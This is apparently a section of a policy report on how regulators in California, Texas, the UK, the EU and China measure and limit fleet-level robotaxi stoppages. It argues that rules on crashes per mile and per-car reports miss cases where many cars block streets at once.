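A supervisor with power over every robot in a city would be an attractive target for attackers. The damage an intruder can do depends on which commands the robots accept. If they accept only restrictions, and only with a valid signature, the intruder can close zones but cannot steer the robots. Dispersal orders can be limited to waiting places already stored on the robots. A general stop is the most dangerous command for an intruder to control, so it should need approval from two people in different organisations. An intruder might also raise the caps to let a crowd form, which is another reason for the fleet manager to keep its own caps.

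The supervisor can tolerate some delay because the robots never wait for it before they brake. A car travelling at 13 metres per second that requests a lease 200 metres before the zone has about 15 seconds to receive an answer, which should normally take less than one. Recognising a surge takes longer, more than three minutes in the detection example with a threshold of 12, and a faster network would barely shorten that.

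Operators may also object that their cars' positions reveal where their customers are. For entry control, a supervisor needs only a temporary number for each car and the zone it wants to enter, not the passenger's destination. But if the supervisor publishes the total number of cars on a street that only two operators use, each can subtract its own cars to find how many the other has there. The supervisor can avoid this by telling operators only whether the street is full and keeping the exact counts for investigators.

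## What regulators measure and require of fleets

On public streets, governments hold most of the power to set fleet-level limits. By late 2026, regulators had begun to count stopped robotaxis and had sometimes restricted whole fleets, but most of their rules still dealt with one car or one company at a time.

### Crash rates and blocked streets

Robotaxi companies usually present their safety record as crashes per mile. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That period includes the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, but the 1,593 stoppage events that evening hardly affect the figure because a car stopped at a junction has not crashed. Crash rates also leave out any delays to ambulances.

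The two kinds of risk also change differently as a fleet grows. Suppose a fleet grows from 1,000 cars to 5,000 while its injury crashes per mile fall by half. By that measure it is twice as safe, but one failed server can now stop five times as many cars. If those cars stop in the same streets as before, the earlier road-blocking formula makes a two-lane street up to 25 times as likely to close, as long as the chance is small. A rate per mile suits crashes because two separate crashes do roughly twice the harm of one, but it doesn't suit stopped cars because a second stopped car can close a street that the first left open.

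The crash figure still matters when a regulator decides how strict to be, because a cap on robotaxis sends some passengers back to human-driven cars, which injure people more often according to Waymo's analysis.

### How California counts stoppages

Since 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) has required companies that carry passengers in driverless cars in the state to report stoppage events. A stoppage event is a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

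For each stop of 120 seconds or more, the company must report the start and end times, the coordinates, what the car was blocking, and when any staff set out and arrived. For stops of 30 seconds or more, it needs to report only monthly figures for the fleet, such as the average and median time before the car moved and the share of cars that staff had to remove.

The fleet figures don't include the number of cars stopped at the same moment. Ten stops of ten minutes produce the same average whether they happen on ten different nights or all at once on one street. The commission's staff could tell the two cases apart by comparing the times and coordinates of the longer stops, but the decision doesn't require anyone to do so. Companies file the reports a month after each quarter ends, so the commission may not learn of a stop on 1 January until 1 May. San Francisco had asked for monthly reports,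 but the commission considered them unnecessary for its purposes.

The definition was a compromise. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that someone had to fetch, while San Francisco thought it could help to record every request for remote assistance. Waymo still objects that nobody can be certain a car needed the assistant's help unless an expert reviews each stop. That is a reasonable objection to a measure of how well the software drives, but it matters much less to an ambulance crew, because the car is in the way whether or not it needed help.

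A better measure of obstruction would be the total time that cars spent blocking lanes, together with the largest number stopped at once in a district. Regulators could calculate both from data that companies already submit, but outsiders may not be able to, because Waymo claims confidentiality for the fleet stoppage data in its quarterly reports. It released the December total voluntarily, without giving up that claim.

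### Reports of immobilised cars

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars to use the roads, adopted new rules that require companies to report vehicle immobilisations. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the car, or drive it in person or remotely. Companies with commercial services report every quarter, and those testing driverless cars report every month.

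This is close to the narrower measure the companies had asked the utilities commission to use. At most 64 of that evening's 1,593 stoppages in San Francisco would count, so a regulator with only the immobilisation reports would miss nearly all of them.

One item in the new reports comes close to describing a fleet-level hazard. Companies must state whether several of their cars were immobilised at the same time within 50 metres of one another, blocking a lane. They must also state whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stood on rail tracks.

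But the two robotaxis at the dark junction described at the start might never appear in these reports. If a remote assistant frees both after ten minutes, neither counts as immobilised, even though together they held up an ambulance for those ten minutes. The 50-metre item would also leave out two cars stuck at opposite ends of a 100-metre block, and two cars from different companies standing side by side.

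### Answering calls within 30 seconds

Some of the April rules implement a state law, AB 1777. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, called it a direct response to incidents in San Francisco, including driverless cars that disrupted traffic and got in the way of fire engines, according to Land Line. Under the version published by FindLaw, which took effect on 1 July 2026, companies must keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Cars must also have a voice link that lets officials beside them reach the company just as fast.

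San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls over about five hours in the December blackout, which is a small workload. If the calls came at random and took five minutes each, three people with no other duties could have answered about 98 per cent of them immediately. The calls probably came in clusters, so a company would want a few more people. Its main task is to keep these staff separate from the assistants who answer the cars.

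The law also requires that the person who answers be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Police and firefighters must have access to the manual override in any car that has one. These duties had been in force for three days when Waymo's cars got stuck at the Presidio fireworks, where the overrides reportedly failed.

### The two-minute duty

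Officials can use an emergency geofencing message to order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. They define the area by an address, a junction or coordinates, and set how long the order lasts. According to the California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave and no more may enter.

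The regulation, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, is weaker. It requires a company only to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes of receiving the message. Suppose 40 cars are in the area. The company sends the instruction after 90 seconds and 34 cars drive out, but four are waiting for a remote assistant and two cannot move. The company has met its deadline even though six cars are still in the firefighters' way.

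The DMV chose this wording deliberately. A draft (California DMV, 2025) had defined the area as one where the operation of driverless cars "is prohibited" until the public agency lifts the order. Commenters objected that this went beyond the law, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

A practical reason for the narrower duty is that a company can control when it sends an instruction but can't guarantee that every car will get out of a street blocked by other traffic. Requiring the company to tell the official which cars remain, and where, would be easier to meet and would help the crews more than the two-minute deadline does. Neither the law nor the DMV's geofencing rule requires this.

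The power is also narrower than an exclusion zone for a large event. The law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action, and a fireworks show planned months ahead hardly fits that definition. Officials could probably use the power only once the crowding had become dangerous, when many of the cars could no longer leave. A message also excludes every car, so it cannot set a limit of 20 cars.

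### Powers over the size of a fleet

The April rules let the DMV restrict a company without suspending its permit. It can reduce the number of cars operating each day in an area, or limit where, when, on which types of road and in what weather they drive. The press release also lists speed limits as a possible restriction. If the cars pose an imminent hazard, the restriction can take effect immediately.

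An imminent hazard means a substantial likelihood of severe injury, or of making a severe injury worse, before the DMV can finish investigating. A delayed ambulance might meet that test, because the patient's condition can get worse during the delay. A street full of stopped cars with no emergency nearby probably would not, so the DMV would have to use its slower powers.

All of these measures respond to a problem that has already appeared. A company needs approval to add a new area, type of road, car model or set of operating hours, or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but not to add more cars. Waymo could therefore carry out its plan to grow from about 4,500 cars to 20,000 without applying to California for a larger fleet, provided it used approved models in approved places.

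The department could still examine fleet growth through the safety case, the structured argument a company must submit to show that its system is acceptably safe. The safety case may include the expected fleet size, and it must cover how the company tests its plans for incidents, for example with simulations or dry runs. Reviewers could ask for a simulated blackout at the planned fleet size, but the rules do not specifically require one or set a result the company must achieve.

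For failures like the suspected one in Wuhan, companies must certify that they monitor their cars over a redundant communications network, and must describe what a car does if the link fails. Describing one car's response does not show whether a district has enough kerb space for 200 cars to do the same thing at once.

Some of California's rules may face a legal challenge. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech argues that the required voice link and in-car indicator may intrude on vehicle design, which the federal government regulates. A rule about how a company directs its fleet looks less vulnerable because it does not require any vehicle equipment.

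### Whether the blackout called for new rules

In January 2026 the utilities commission asked robotaxi companies about the blackout, as part of a rulemaking it had opened in August 2025. Waymo replied that the proceeding had nothing to address, because its cars had recognised dead traffic lights in the vast majority of cases and it had already made improvements. It also described a round-the-clock team of incident managers who can call on more than 100 specialists.

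San Francisco's transport agency replied with the emergency dispatch records, which Waymo could not have supplied. The company wrote that it could not speculate about the experience of emergency crews and that it knew of two occasions when crews had moved a car. The city found at least four. But it had no record of when each car had stopped or why. After the July fireworks, the mayor asked the state for tougher rules.

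As Waymo argues, a rule about dark traffic lights would mostly repeat what the company has already done. But a company's voluntary fix does not bind its competitors, and it covers only the failure that has already happened. A rule about outcomes would avoid both problems. For instance, it could require a company to suspend new trips in a district once a set number of its cars have blocked lanes there for five minutes. The company could decide how to stay below that number, and the same rule would apply after an earthquake.

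### Restrictions imposed on whole fleets

Regulators have restricted entire fleets several times, mostly without limiting how many cars can gather in one place.

| Restriction | What prompted it | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise in San Francisco, August 2023 | Crashes, including one with a fire engine | Cars on the road at once: 50 by day, 150 at night |
| China, 2026, lifted by late July | The Wuhan stoppage | New permits for driverless cars |
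| Waymo in California, November 2026 | Cars in closed construction zones | Driving on freeways |

The Cruise restriction comes closest to a fleet-level limit. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and the company agreed. That reduced the number of cars a lost connection could stop, but 50 cars could still fill a street with room for 20. Two months later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

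China's was the only one of the three that followed a mass stoppage. Its freeze on new permits halted expansion and gave regulators time to investigate, but did nothing about the cars already on the road. The draft standard completed in June covers how each car should respond when it loses its connection. If every car responds by stopping, a fleet that meets the standard could still block a city.

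On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both testing and rides, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports. The ban followed violations that any of the cars could have avoided on its own. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May.

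The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped using freeways in all five operating areas where it had been driving on them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Only a few cars had entered the closures, but restricting the whole fleet makes sense for a fault in shared software. Trips that would have used a freeway may now go through city streets, where a stopped car is more likely to block an ambulance.

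### Federal rules, Texas and other countries

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. It also requires reports of crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. This requirement does not cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it. In July 2026, federal regulators warned about robotaxis and first responders, but a warning has less force than a recall. A recall requires a defect in the vehicle, as with Waymo's cars and police hand signals, but a shortage of remote assistants is hard to describe as a defect in any one car.

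Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless services in 2026. Companies must certify, among other things, that their cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The state can restrict or suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin could not set its own limit on the number of these cars in a street.

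Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local bodies more influence. A permit for a driverless passenger service specifies the area and vehicles, and can carry other conditions. The authority granting it must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities likely to be affected, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. A permit condition could therefore limit the number of cars in a district, although the Act does not require such a limit.

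European Union rules from 2022 approve vehicles by type. They initially limited each type to 1,500 cars a year, which restricted production but not how many of those cars an operator could send to one street. The United Nations' work on a regulation for automated driving likewise concentrates on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and its monitoring of vehicles in use.

### Robots and totals that the rules leave out

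California's robotaxi reports do not cover delivery robots on the pavement. Many American states have laws for these robots, but they mostly limit each robot's speed and weight. San Francisco was an exception in December 2017, when it limited testing to three robots per company and nine in the whole city. This was a fleet-level limit across several operators, and officials could check it by counting permits. It would be far too strict for a commercial service, but a city could set a similar total for each district.

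In warehouses, regulators learn mainly about injuries. A fleet that blocks a fire exit for an hour and hurts nobody does not have to appear in any public record, so there is little evidence of how often this happens. The European Union's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a machine remotely, stop or start it, and move it to a safe position. These capabilities are useful in a fleet supervisor, but the regulation requires them for each machine and does not require anyone to count how many machines are standing in one aisle.

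The same gap exists for humanoids in factories and homes. Existing machinery rules can cover a humanoid's strength, speed and stability, but a building with 50 of them from five suppliers may have nobody responsible for the total load on its floors or the number waiting at its doors.

Robotaxi totals are also incomplete. California's two agencies collect reports from each company separately, and the 50-metre item covers only cars of the same manufacturer. The DMV can reduce one company's fleet in an area, but no standing rule requires anyone to add up the robotaxis all companies send to one street.
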